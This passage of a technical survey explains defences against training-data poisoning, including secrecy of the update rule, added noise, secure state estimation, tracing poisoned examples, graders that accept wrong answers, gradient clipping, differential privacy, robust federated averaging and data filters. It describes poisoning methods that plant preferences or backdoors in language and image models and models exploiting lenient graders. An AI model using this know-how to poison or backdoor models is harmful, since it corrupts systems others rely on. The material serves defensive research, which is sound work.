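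The inference is limited because the theorem assumes exact measurements of the whole state, and because honest data can push a learner in directions that the attacker's experiment never reached. In simulations of systems with ten state variables, three of four standard methods recovered the visible part almost exactly without noise, but their errors grew with noise. The fourth, which used gradient-based training, did not recover it exactly even without noise. A neural network is also nonlinear, so its behaviour near one state may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

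### Secrecy as a defence

Kerckhoffs's principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Defenders can replace a leaked key more easily than a whole design. For a learning system, the principle means that a defence should still work when the attacker knows the update rule.

One reason to follow w is that feedback can make up for not knowing the learning rate. Suppose an attacker believes that the toy learner's rate η is 0.1 and sends y = 50 − 9w to bring w to 5, but the true rate is 0.05. If w starts at 4.5, it moves to 4.75 instead of 5, then to 4.875, and the error keeps halving with each example. If the true rate is 0.2, w swings between 4.5 and 5.5, but the attacker can calculate the correct rate from the first overshoot.

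Attackers can also copy a model to practise on. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (2021) describes the usual method, which is to send a model many queries and train a surrogate model on its answers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reports recovering the complete final layer of commercial language models through their public interfaces. That layer is a small part of a model, and the attack needs an interface that reveals the probabilities of possible next words or lets users adjust them. Neither method reveals the update rule, but an attacker with a surrogate can test poisoned data on it under a range of plausible rules.

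The usefulness of this practice depends on transfer, which is whether poison made for one model works on another. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) tested simple classifiers of handwritten digits and found that success depended mainly on how well the surrogate aligned with the target. In some cases, poison made for a surrogate did more damage than poison made for the target. Attacks usually do less damage when the attacker knows less, though. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* reports that attacks still transfer, but less effectively, when the attacker has limited knowledge of how the target represents its data.

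Experiments on image classifiers give similar evidence. In *MetaPoison* (2020), poison that made up 1% of the data kept working when the researchers changed the learning rate, the batch size and the random starting parameters. It also transferred between three network designs, though unevenly. Poison made on a residual network succeeded more than 70% of the time on the others. *Witches' Brew* (2020) found that poison transferred to unknown designs on a large collection of photographs when only 0.1% of the data was poisoned.

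With language models, transfer can depend on how the attacker makes the poison. In subliminal learning, a model instructed to love cats writes apparently unrelated text, such as lists of numbers, and a second model trained on that text sometimes comes to favour cats too (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026). The effect fell almost to zero when researchers trained a Qwen model on text from GPT-4o, so keeping the identity of the base model secret might have stopped such an attack.

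Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, changed the method and obtained transfer between most of the models they tried. They instructed Gemma-3 to favour Ronald Reagan and trained three other models on text it wrote. The preference transferred with success rates of 6%, 74% and 96%, compared with zero for models trained on clean text. The lowest rate was for Gemma-4, which is from the same family as Gemma-3, so similarity between models is not a reliable guide to transfer. Every example in the attack data sets was poisoned, which gives the attacker far more influence than most real attackers have.

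Secrecy therefore makes attacks less reliable and may force an attacker to use more poison or make more attempts. It protects best against an attacker who needs the system to learn one exact model and cannot observe the result, and much less against one who would accept many different models or who can observe the result and adjust the attack.

### What randomness hides

A defender can also make the updates partly random. Even an attacker who knows the full update rule then cannot predict a particular state, but they can still predict the average, which is often enough for their purposes.

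Suppose the toy learner tosses a coin for each example and ignores half of them. On average, its update becomes

new w = 0.95w + 0.05y

An attacker who always sends y = 10 needs ten examples instead of five to bring the average w from 2 to above 5. The average still approaches 10, and the learner also follows honest data half as fast. Adding random noise to w does not change the average speed. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per update, an attacker who always sends 8 still holds w at 8 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.23. w varies by the same amount when all the data are honest.

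Noise can also make the update rule harder to learn. In *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who watches an industrial plant, estimates its dynamics, and then takes control while sending false readings to the operator. The attacker goes undetected if the estimate is accurate enough. With the settings from one of their examples, their formula gives the attacker at least a 85% chance of going undetected after watching for 50 steps, and at least 99% after 100, if the detector tests a long enough record.

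In a simulation, adding random noise to the control signal lowered the attacker's chances of success for a given watching time, but the attacker could compensate by watching longer. Khojasteh and colleagues also warn that strong noise can help some attackers learn faster, because it acts as a persistently exciting input and makes the plant's response easier to distinguish from other disturbances.

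Randomness protects better when the attacker has to act before the defender makes a secret choice. Two examples are training on a random part of a larger data set and the bandit algorithm of Gupta and colleagues.

### Two versions of the truth

The defender's problem can be unsolvable even if the defender knows the update rule completely. Suppose four sources report the same quantity, two as 3 and two as 5, and the defender knows that an attacker may control up to two of them. Either the true value is 3 and the attacker controls the sources that reported 5, or the true value is 5 and the attacker controls the sources that reported 3. Both explanations fit the reports equally well, so the defender can't tell from the reports which is right. If a fifth, honest source also reports 3, a true value of 5 would require the attacker to control three sources, which is over the limit of two.

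Control theorists study this problem as secure state estimation, which means working out a system's state when an attacker controls some of its sensors. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) gave an exact condition for linear systems in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*. A defender can always recover the true state despite q corrupted sensors if and only if every two different states would at some point produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

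Suppose the true state is P, and only 2q sensors would read differently if the state were Q. The attacker takes over q of them and makes them report the readings they would give under Q. The defender then sees q sensors that match P and q that match Q, while the rest match both. Either group of q could be the corrupted one, so the defender cannot tell whether the state is P or Q.

The number of correctable sensors is therefore always less than half of the total. Almost all linear systems reach the maximum this allows, because over time every sensor's readings come to reflect the whole state. Even then, finding the smallest set of corrupted sensors that explains the data can take an impractical amount of computation. For nonlinear systems, *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) also requires more than twice as many sensors as the attacker controls.

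Sources of training data are less helpful than such sensors, because many of them contain nothing about the question at issue. If a thousand websites contribute to a training set but only four mention a certain medicine, an attacker who controls two of the four can create a tie about it, even if most of the thousand are honest. The defender needs an honest majority among the sources that could reveal the lie, or outside information, such as one report known to be honest.

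Honest sources also disagree with each other, so a defender cannot treat every difference as a lie. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) deals with noisy sensors, some of which an attacker may corrupt by any amount. The defender cannot expect to recover the exact state, but can bound the error of the estimate.

When the sensor readings fit several states, a defender may not need to know which is the true one, because one control input may be safe for all of them. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) follows Kerckhoffs's principle in assuming that the attacker knows the system and the defence. Its method lists every state that fits the readings and looks for an input that is safe for all of them. Such an input exists for every possible attack if, among other conditions, the states that the attacker can make look alike never differ in anything that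 affects safety.

### Tracing poison after the harm

A defender who notices a wrong prediction has information that the training data did not contain. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one such prediction to search for the poisoned examples that caused it. The method starts from influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected the model's loss on a chosen item. Used directly, influence functions often miss the poisoned examples or flag thousands of clean ones.

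Their method gives the affected image a random label, blurs it, rotates it or alters its colours, and recalculates every training example's influence after each change. These changes break the link between the image and the poison, so the influence of poisoned examples tends to drop sharply each time. The influence of an honest example may also drop after some of the changes, but seldom after nearly all of them. The method flags the examples whose influence drops after nearly every change, and the defender retrains the model without them.

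Li and colleagues tested three attacks on an 18-layer residual network and two collections of small photographs, poisoning between 0.25% and 1% of the images. One attack added a faint pattern across the whole image, and another added a small patch, as in BadNets. The third, Witches' Brew, made faint changes to images without changing their labels.

| Attack | Data | Share of poisoned images found | Share of flagged images that were poisoned |
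|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 13.3% |
| Faint pattern | CIFAR-100 | 100% | 2.9% |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-100 | 62.4% | 2.1% |
| Patch | CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| Patch | CIFAR-100 | 96.9% | 37.3% |

In all six cases, retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack's success rate to below 5%. The best rival methods did so in three. But most of the flagged images were clean. To remove 500 images with the faint pattern from CIFAR-10, the defender had to discard about 3,800 of the 50,000 training images. Accuracy fell only slightly because many clean images remained.

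The results for Witches' Brew show that a defender can stop an attack without finding all the poison. On CIFAR-10, the method found less than a fifth of the poisoned images, and removing them reduced the attack's success rate to zero. Removing the rest instead left it at 100%, so the attack evidently depended on the few images the method found.

The method depends on starting from an image the model misclassified. When Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image instead, the Witches' Brew attack still succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, although the method worked on CIFAR-100. Starting from more misclassified images helps. With the patch attack on a set of larger photographs, the share of flagged images that were poisoned rose from 49% with one misclassified image to 67% with ten. A defender has no such images until the attacker uses the backdoor, unless testing happens to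 trigger it first.

### Graders that accept wrong answers

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning with an automatic grader. The model answers a question, the grader accepts or rejects the answer, and training makes accepted answers more likely. A grader that runs programs against a set of tests, for example, may accept a program that passes them but fails on other inputs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) asked in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* whether the training record could reveal such errors. These errors can occur without an attacker, but the defender again has to decide which data to trust.

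They compare two worlds with the same model, questions and grader. Every accepted answer is correct in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. Training depends only on the grader's decisions, which are the same in both worlds, so any given training record is equally likely in both. A monitor that uses only the record will therefore raise false alarms in the first world as often as it raises correct ones in the second.

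Knowing that a grader makes errors is not enough to correct them. Suppose it accepts two answers to a question, X and Y, but only X is correct in one possible world and only Y in another. A developer who wants to make wrong answers less likely without making correct ones less likely must lower the probability of only the wrong answer, which is Y in the first world and X in the second. The record of the grader's decisions is the same in both worlds, so a correction based only on that record must also be the same, and it fails in at least one. Moya and colleagues proved that no such correction can guarantee success in every world that fits the grader's decisions.

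The proof assumes that the grader accepts every correct answer and that the developer has no other information about correctness. A developer who can read the answers, or who knows which kinds of error are likely, can rule out some of these worlds. Audits do this systematically, since each one shows whether a particular accepted answer is correct, much as the misclassified image in Delta-Influence shows that something has gone wrong.

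The researchers designed a correction that makes the errors found by audits less likely. They first remove the part that would change how fast the overall acceptance rate rises. Every accepted answer is correct or wrong, so the probability that the correction takes from wrong ones goes to correct ones. Their guarantee requires the audits to cover every accepted error that the model might produce, and the correction to be stronger than the grader's rewards are in pushing the model towards errors.

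In a test of the method, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The guarantee did not cover auditing only a quarter, which probably worked because the errors were all much alike. Errors of many unrelated kinds would be harder to correct from a small sample.

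### Limiting influence without detection

A defender who cannot tell honest data from poisoned data may still be able to limit the damage. Suppose the toy learner trains equally often on four sources, two honest ones that give the label 3 and two that an attacker controls, and accepts only labels between 0 and 10. The attacker can move the average label, and with it the long-run average of w, anywhere between 1.5 and 6.5, but no further. Even without knowing which two sources are honest, the defender can be sure that an attacker who controls half of the data can shift this average by at most 5, half of the permitted range.

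A defender can bound the attacker's effect on the system if each example's contribution is limited and the attacker's share of the data is capped. The cap needs support from outside the data, such as a check that four sources really are four different people. Even then, the bound helps only if the defender can tolerate every state within it. The web attacks that Kloft and Laskov tested needed shifts of less than a fifth of the detector's radius, so a bound of half a radius would have stopped none of them.

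A uniform limit also cannot favour correct data over wrong data. In the digit task, the model's preparatory training used 30% correct answers, 30% errors that the grader would accept, and 40% answers it would reject. Keeping the model close to that starting point would have prevented most of the fall in correct answers, but it would also have prevented the rise to 97%, which required the audits.

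## Limiting the effect of each update

A defender who accepts data from anyone can still limit how far each example moves the model. The learning rate η does this in every learner that uses gradient descent, but lowering it reduces the effect of honest and poisoned examples equally. Clipping reduces the effect of only those examples whose gradients are longer than a chosen limit C. It scales those gradients down to length C without changing their direction.

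### Clipping each example

Suppose each step averages the clipped gradients of a batch of B examples. At worst, an attacker who replaces one example turns a gradient of length C into one of the same length that points the opposite way. This changes the sum of the gradients by 2C, their average by 2C/B, and the step by

2ηC/B

With η = 0.01, C = 1 and B = 100, one such replacement can directly move the parameters by at most 0.0002. A thousand replacements over the whole of training can directly move them by at most 0.2 in total.

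The program has to clip each gradient before averaging. Developers often clip only the average, to prevent unusually large steps. If 99 gradients have length 1 and a poisoned one has length 10,000, the average points almost exactly in the attacker's chosen direction, and clipping it shortens it without changing that direction. Replacing one example can then change the step by up to 2ηC, or 0.02, where η is the learning rate and C is the clipping threshold. That is a hundred times the limit when the program clips each gradient first.

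In the one-parameter model, we can work out where clipped training ends up. Suppose x is 1 in every example, the honest labels are all 3, and the attacker supplies a share v of the data, with enormous labels. Each poisoned example pulls w up with strength C. Each honest example pulls it back with strength w − 3, but never more than C. If v is less than half, the two sides balance when w exceeds 3 by

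vC/(1 − v)

With a clipping threshold of C = 1 and an attacker who controls v = 5% of the data, w settles 0.053 too high. Kloft and Laskov's fixed-window detector had the same limit. But clipping also restricts how strongly honest data can pull w back, so an attacker who controls more than half of the data can eventually move w as far as they like.

Clipping has the same effect on honest but unusual examples. If the 5% were honest and their labels were really 23, the correct average would be 4, but the clipped learner would still settle at 3.053. *Clip21* (2023) calls this distortion clipping bias, which arises when a program clips several gradients separately and then averages them.

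Clipping helps against poisoning because poisoned examples tend to have long gradients. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues overlaid pictures of coats on 100 pictures of dresses, labelled the results as dresses and added them to the training data. The poisoned images had longer gradients than clean ones, especially when the model had already learned the clean data, since clean examples then produced only small gradients. The poisoned gradients also pointed in different directions from the clean ones, which clipping does not correct.

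### How a small push can grow

Limiting how far poisoned examples directly move the model does not by itself limit how far the final model moves. Once a poisoned example has moved the model, every later honest example produces a different gradient than it otherwise would have. These differences can shrink or enlarge the original displacement.

In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) compared two training runs whose data differ in one example, to study how well a trained model handles new data. Their calculation also applies to poisoning. The gap between the runs can grow whenever they train on the example that differs. When both train on the same example, the effect on the gap depends on the shape of the loss. A convex loss never curves downwards, so it has no separate valleys. A strongly convex loss curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount γ. The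 largest curvature, upwards or downwards, is β.

| Loss | What a step on a shared example does to the gap |
|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Multiplies it by at most 1 − ηγ |
| Convex | Never widens it |
| Non-convex | Can multiply it by up to 1 + ηβ |

The first two rows require a learning rate that is small enough for the loss's curvature. The toy learner's loss is strongly convex, so displacements shrink over time. When two runs receive the same label y, each updates its w to 0.9w + 0.1y, which reduces the gap between them by a tenth. After ten honest examples, a displacement of 1 is down to 0.35. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, displacements may never fade, but their combined effect is at most their sum. The thousand replacements could then move the final model by at most 0.2.

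*Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2024) proved that clipping can break this guarantee even when the loss is convex. Suppose two runs have reached (51, 0) and (0, 0), where the next example's gradients are (2, 10) and (1, 0). With η = 1, an ordinary step reduces the distance between the runs from 51 to 50.99. A clipping limit of 1 shrinks the first gradient to about (0.2, 0.98) and leaves the second unchanged, so the distance grows to 51.8. This problem doesn't arise in linear and logistic regression. Altschuler and Talwar explain in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) that, for models of this type, clipping amounts to training on a different loss that is also convex.

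Neural networks have non-convex losses, so later honest updates can amplify a small displacement caused by an attacker. For example, the loss ¼(w² − 1)² has valleys at −1 and 1 and a ridge at 0. If w is −0.001, ten replaced examples that each push it by 0.0002 could move it across the ridge to 0.001. If all later updates are honest and η is 0.01, then after 800 steps w is about 0.95 instead of −0.95, so the displacement has grown from 0.002 to 1.9.

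Lowering the learning rate during training does not always prevent such growth. *Stability of SGD* (2021) constructed a non-convex loss for which the expected gap grows at least as fast as a power of the training time, even though the learning rate falls at every step. In experiments with real networks, *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge towards different valleys, but that this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on.

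Even when a model is sensitive, an attacker can control it only if they know which way a push will move it. An attacker who planted web pages in advance could hardly predict this. Pang and colleagues' attacker saw the parameters throughout, so they could make a network collapse despite clipping.

A penalty on large parameters counteracts the growth. Hardt and colleagues showed that a penalty of strength μ reduces the largest possible factor to 1 + η(β − μ), so a strong enough penalty makes every gap shrink. But in the two-valley example, a penalty that stops all growth also removes both valleys and leaves w at 0 whatever the data. Clipping alone gives no general limit on the gap, though interval bounds on training can sometimes show how far it could grow for a particular network.

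### Differential privacy

Adding random noise allows a guarantee that does not depend on convexity. Suppose the program in the two-valley example first adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to w. Without an attack, w has a 46% chance of ending up in the valley at 1. The attacker's push of 0.002 raises this to 54%. The push may still send the model to the other valley, but it changes the probability only slightly.

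Differential privacy defines this idea formally. Researchers developed it to protect people whose records are in a data set. Training is ε-differentially private if changing any one example multiplies the probability of any set of final models by at most e^ε. The usual method for neural networks is DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise at every step.

Changing k examples one after another multiplies these probabilities by at most e^(kε). Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this to limit what poisoning can achieve. They gave the attacker a cost that is zero if the model is exactly what the attacker wants and positive otherwise, and proved that

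expected cost with poison ≥ e^(−kε) × expected cost without poison

If ε is 0.1, an attacker who changes 10 examples cannot bring the expected cost below 37% of its clean value. If the attacker changes 100, the limit falls to 0.005%, which gives no useful protection. The attacker must change at least seven examples to halve the cost. A larger data set does not change these numbers unless the defender uses it to choose a smaller ε.

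For rare harms, applying the definition to the attacker's chance of success is more informative. If training on clean data produces a dangerous model once in 1,000 runs, an attacker who changes 10 examples can raise this to at most 2.7 in 1,000. If the attacker changes 100 examples, the calculated limit is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

DP-SGD gives a slightly weaker guarantee, which also lets each probability rise by a small extra amount δ. An attacker who can change enough examples might then reduce the cost to zero. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the clean cost is 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is one in 100,000, the guarantee doesn't rule this out once the attacker can change 93 examples.

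The noise makes the model less accurate. Suppose a program reports the average of n labels between 0 and 10. Changing one label can move the average by up to 10/n, and a standard method for making the result private adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14/(nε). With ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.14 for 1,000 labels and 1.4 for 100. An attacker who changes 10 of 1,000 labels can move the average by up to 0.1, which is less than the typical noise, but an attacker who changes 100 of the 1,000 can move it by up to 1, about seven times the typical noise.

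The noise does more harm to models with many parameters, because the program adds noise to every parameter, while the clipping limit applies to the gradient as a whole. With a million parameters, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each has a total length of about 1, which is the maximum length of a gradient clipped at C = 1. Averaging over larger batches helps, because the noise needed to hide one example shrinks as the batch grows.

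Longer training also requires more noise to keep the same privacy guarantee, because in the standard analysis ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Altschuler and Talwar proved that ε eventually stops growing for smooth convex losses when the parameters are confined to a bounded region. In that setting, steps that don't use the attacker's example never widen the gap between a run with that example and a run without it, so later noise can hide the effect of earlier examples. This argument fails for neural networks, and ε keeps growing in some simple non-convex examples. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023) gives a way to prove that ε levels off without convexity when clipping or smoothing bounds each update, but it is unclear whether the method covers training with a penalty on large parameters.

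Ma and colleagues also attacked differentially private learners. On 317 artificial data points with ε = 0.1, changing 10 points achieved little, but the attacks worked better as the number rose to 100. In a test on 1,598 wines with ε = 1, the attacker tried to make the learner rate a poor wine highly, and changing 100 examples moved the prediction substantially closer to the high rating. The attacks always had much less effect than the theorem allows, so either differential privacy protects better than the theorem guarantees or stronger attacks exist.

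Hong and colleagues tested DP-SGD as a general defence, including with too little noise to provide meaningful privacy. It halved the performance lost to randomly flipped labels and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poisoned image. When attackers could add several images, DP-SGD increased the number they needed. It was relatively ineffective against one strong attack on overall accuracy, though the researchers considered that attack unrealistic. With so little noise, the theorem's guarantee is almost empty, so these results support clipping and noise as practical measures but are not evidence for the formal guarantee.

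### Averaging across contributors

Limiting the effect of each example is useless in federated learning, because a dishonest contributor can send a false gradient directly. The server has to limit the effect of each contributor instead. Researchers call a contributor Byzantine if it may send anything, and call a rule for combining gradients robust if its result stays close to the average of the honest gradients. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) explains that such rules need an honest majority and a limit on how much honest contributors differ.

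For a single parameter, three common rules work as follows. The median takes the middle value. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Clipping around a running centre starts from an earlier estimate, such as the previous round's result, and limits how far each contributor can move the new result from that estimate.

Suppose five honest contributors send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0, and two attackers also contribute. The trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest values. The running centre is 1.0, with a limit of 0.5.

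| Rule | Both attackers send 100 | Both attackers send 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 29.3 | 1.06 |
| Median | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Clipping around a running centre | 1.14 | 1.06 |

When the attackers send 100, the robust rules leave only a small error. The attackers can shift the median just as far by sending 1.2, a value that an honest contributor also sent. If they do this in every round, the errors all point the same way. With η = 0.01, an error of 0.1 per round adds up to a displacement of 1 over 1,000 rounds. Random errors in the honest average would mostly cancel, leaving a typical displacement of about 0.02.

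Such an attack is even harder to notice in a large model. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest gradients vary in each with a standard deviation of 0.14. A typical honest gradient is then about 140 away from the honest average. An attacker who shifts every parameter by 0.1 is only 100 away, so a filter that rejects distant gradients would reject honest ones first. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* that newer rules with added clipping or filtering were also vulnerable to carefully designed attacks.

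Momentum narrows the range of values these attackers can send without standing out. Each honest contributor sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one, so random errors from different rounds partly cancel. If the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the random variation falls to about 23% of its original size. In the example, honest values would then lie between about 0.95 and 1.05. Attackers who stayed within this range could shift the median by only 0.023 per round, for a total push of 0.23 instead of 1.

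*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) combines momentum with differential privacy for each contributor's whole data set. Part of the error in its guarantee disappears with longer training. For strongly convex losses, the error that remains matches the proven minimum for any method. A very long running average lags behind the current model because it includes gradients from earlier versions.

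Momentum cannot remove lasting differences between honest contributors. Suppose four of them always send 0 and two always send 10 because their data differ. The honest average is 3.33. If one attacker also sends 0, the plain average is 2.86, while the median is 0 because it ignores the honest minority. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proved that the plain average can do better than robust rules when contributors' data differ enough and the attacker can change only labels. The plain average would still fail against an attacker who could send 1,000,000.

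### Turning gradient attacks into poisoned data

An attacker who can supply only data seems much weaker than one who sends gradients directly. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 adjustable numbers, while a gradient has one for every model parameter, so most gradients do not correspond to any image. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) also found that arbitrary false gradients can harm a model's performance on new data more than poisoned data can.

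Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, showed that poisoned data can still do much of the same damage. Their attacker works out a harmful gradient, then adjusts images until the images' combined gradient is as close to it as possible. Privacy researchers had used this method, gradient inversion, to reconstruct private images from their gradients. The attacker sees the parameters before every step, has data similar to the training set, and adds new poisoned images to each batch.

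The researchers tested a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. When training used a plain average of the gradients, attackers who sent gradients directly and made up 1% of the batch reduced the network to guessing. A version of the small-shift attack that used the same share of poisoned images, all with valid pixel values, made three of four training runs collapse.

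The damage from poisoning depended heavily on the update rule. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, limits the size of each step by rescaling it according to the size of recent gradients, and this kept poisoned images from destroying the model. With 20% poison, the model's best accuracy fell from 67% to between 61% and 63%, and reaching it took up to 34 passes through the data instead of 4. Attackers who sent gradients directly were less restricted, and they still reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

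They also tested Multi-Krum, a robust rule that averages only the gradients closest to their neighbours. With 5% poison, it kept fewer than 0.1% of the poisoned gradients when the attacker pushed directly against the honest average, but 91% when the attacker used small shifts. Some of these attacks seriously damaged the model, although Multi-Krum made it more robust overall. Requiring poisoned images to stay close to real ones weakened the attack on plain gradient descent, because it left fewer gradients available to the attacker.

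These results show that poisoned data can be harmful even when contributors have no direct access to the gradients. They do not show that someone who plants web pages before training could destroy a model with 1% of its data, because that person can neither see the parameters nor supply new data at each step.

### Many contributors with little data each

In some federated systems, many people each contribute only a few examples. In *Near Optimal Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attack*, Yu and Fang (2026) studied how well any defence can work in this case. They assumed that contributors calculate gradients honestly, but that an attacker has corrupted some of the contributors' data sets. They measured the damage as how much the model's error rate exceeds that of the best available model.

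For m contributors with n examples each, whose honest data all come from the same source, their method keeps the damage to roughly

√(1/n) + √(d/(mn))

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Here d measures how flexible the model is. The second term disappears as the number of contributors grows, but the first does not. Yu and Fang also proved that with unlimited contributors, no method can guarantee damage that shrinks faster than √(1/n).

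Small honest data sets differ by chance. If half of all examples have the label yes, the share of yes labels in a set of 25 typically differs from 50% by about 10 percentage points. Corrupted data sets that all contain 60% yes labels therefore look ordinary individually, although together they shift the result. With 100 examples each, the typical difference is 5 points. Collecting four times as much data from each contributor therefore halves the unavoidable damage, but recruiting more contributors does not reduce it.

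Yu and Fang's method detects differences between contributors' data sets instead of between their gradients. Before training the main model, it trains a second model whose answers vary as much as possible from one contributor to another. Contributors who stand out then get less weight in the main training. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with flipped labels and backdoors, Yu and Fang report higher accuracy and less success for the attacker than with three existing robust rules, including Krum.

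If honest contributors have lasting differences, the guarantee has an additional term that depends on how alike their data are. This term does not shrink as n grows, and the proved minimum also contains it. Collecting more data from each contributor therefore helps only until chance differences become smaller than the lasting ones.

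## Limiting who supplies data and what it can change

Clipping and robust averaging let anyone supply data but limit how much each example or contributor can affect an update. A defender can also reject some examples, restrict who can supply data, or restrict which parts of the model the data can change.

### Filters as limits on the attacker's inputs

A filter accepts only examples from a permitted set, and the learner trains on those. The toy learner's rule against labels above 10 is a filter. For images or text, a common filter rejects any example too far from the average of its class.

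Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two rules for filtering training data, used together. The sphere rule rejects points beyond a set distance from the centre of their class. The slab rule measures distance only along the line joining the centres of the two classes. They assumed the attacker knew the filter and all the honest data.

Instead of trying one attack after another, the researchers calculated a limit on the damage any attack could do. For a given model, the worst poisoned data the filter permits are copies of a single example, the permitted one with the highest loss. With ε poisoned examples per honest one, the loss is therefore at most

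U(w) = average loss on honest data + ε × highest loss of any permitted example

Training chooses the model with the lowest total loss, so the smallest value of U over all models is an upper limit on the loss after any attack. The limit is approximate because it assumes the model does about as well on new data as on training data and that the filter removes no important honest examples.

The filter worked well on two sets of images, handwritten 1s and 7s and photographs of dogs and fish. Even with 30 poisoned examples per 100 honest ones, no attack raised the error rate above 4%, and the calculated limits were 7% and 10%. On film reviews, 3 poisoned examples per 100 raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, which gave the attacker many ways to construct poisoned examples that the filter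 would accept.

These filters used the true class centres, which a real defender would have to estimate from data that may be poisoned. When Steinhardt and colleagues estimated the centres from such data, 30 poisoned examples per 100 raised the error rate on the digits to 40%. The poisoned points had moved the centres and turned the line between them, so the filter accepted points it would otherwise have rejected. The image data were still safe with up to 5 poisoned examples per 100.

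### When a filter makes an attack impossible

A filter can make some models impossible for an attacker to produce. Suppose a logistic model has one parameter, w, and predicts yes when wx is positive. Honest contributors' yes examples cluster around x = 2 and their no examples around x = −2, so w should be positive. Training on a yes example with a positive x raises w, and so does training on a no example with a negative x.

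If the filter accepts only examples within 1 of their class centre, every yes example has x between 1 and 3, and every no example has x between −3 and −1. Every example the attacker can send then raises w, so the attacker cannot make a positive w negative. If the filter allows a distance of 2.5, the attacker can send yes examples with x = −0.5, each of which lowers w.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri extended this reasoning to online logistic regression with many parameters in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019). Each example pushes the parameters in the direction of its input if the label is yes, and in the opposite direction if it is no. If the filter permits pushes of every small size straight towards the target model, a simple attack reaches the target quickly, and each further digit of precision takes only a fixed number of extra examples. If all the permitted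 pushes lie in a convex set that contains no point in the direction of the target, no attack can reach it, however many examples it uses. The table applies these conditions to four filters.

| Filter | Attack is easy if | Attack is impossible if |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the length of inputs | Always | Never |
| Labels from a trusted annotator | Correctly labelled examples include small pushes straight towards the target | Correctly labelled examples all lie in a convex set that misses the target's direction |
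| Sphere rule | The permitted distance is greater than the distance from zero to either class centre | Both class centres push away from the target, and the permitted distance is too small to reverse either push |
| Slab rule | The permitted band for either class has zero inside it | Neither band has zero inside it, and all permitted examples push away from the target |

A tighter limit on length only slows the attack, because the attacker can still choose any direction. Trusted labels protect better because, if the correct labels follow a linear rule, every correctly labelled example pushes the model at least partly towards that rule. An attacker who chooses only the inputs can therefore skew the model but can't reverse it. Each impossibility result rules out only one target model, so an attacker may still be able to reach another harmful one.

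In tests on four data sets, the attacker tried to reverse the trained model. The slab rule was the strongest filter and could make this impossible while accepting 70% to 80% of honest examples. The limit on length was the weakest. For the sphere and slab rules, the researchers calculated the class centres from clean data that the attacker could not change, so the tests do not cover the weakness that Steinhardt and colleagues found.

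When a tenth of the stream was poisoned, the model usually made the fewest errors with a filter that accepted 70% or 90% of honest examples, because stricter filters slowed learning from honest examples too much.

The damage an attacker can do also depends on how difficult the task is. Wang and colleagues compared two artificial tasks, each with a limit on input length and one poisoned example for every ten honest ones. In the first, the input was a single number, 1 or −1, and the attacker could not cause errors on more than 10% of honest examples. In the second, the input had 10,000 numbers, and each honest example carried information about only one of them. The attacker could then almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples.

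### Quotas and fake accounts

A filter judges each example separately, so an attacker can still send many acceptable ones. A quota limits how many examples each contributor can send. Suppose there are 1,000 honest contributors and each account may send ten examples. An attacker with one account supplies about 0.1% of the data, but an attacker with 500 accounts supplies a third. In Kloft and Laskov's detector, the extra accounts would raise the limit on the centre's average displacement from 0.001 radii to 0.5. This limit is v/(1 − v), where v is the attacker's share of the data.

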